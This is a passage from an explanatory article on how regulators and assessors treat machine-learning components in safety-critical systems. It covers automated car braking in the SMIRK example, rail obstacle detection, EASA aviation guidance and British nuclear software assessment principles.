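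This only works if a conventional channel can do the job. SMIRK's radar can detect that something is in the way, but it can't tell a pedestrian from a traffic cone. If the radar could brake by itself, the car would stop for cones, so the designers let the network block braking. As a result, the car doesn't brake for pedestrians the network misses. Railways can often fall back on a separate train protection system at signals, but there may be no such system for obstacles on the track, and then the network's error rate matters again.

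### What assessors have accepted

The rail industry still kept AI out of safety functions in 2026, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give obstacle detection as a case where the stakes are too high to use it. Production-grade networks can detect and recognise trackside signals, but they do not serve as the basis for a safety claim. This account comes from a train manufacturer rather than an assessor. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues want the situation to change, and propose research on robustness, operating conditions and explanations of the network's answers.

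Aviation has moved cautiously. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's first usable guidance, which covered only Level 1 applications, in which machine learning assists a human. EASA requested generalisation bounds in its later guidance, which was still not binding in autumn 2026.

For cars, developers choose and defend their own numbers, and outsiders rarely learn what an assessor thought of them. Borg's group found that companies were very reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest liability, and that legal discussions could stall a research project. The group had to obscure which partner had contributed what before it could publish its safety case, even though the car was hypothetical.

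British nuclear regulation, which has much longer experience with software safety cases, calls for confidence without setting a numerical level. After Sizewell B, the industry's assessment principles came to require that a team independent of the supplier check the finished software and that the testing be independently reviewed. During a government study of such systems, someone suggested adding an "as confident as reasonably practicable" rule to match the existing rule for risk. Nobody had adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2011.
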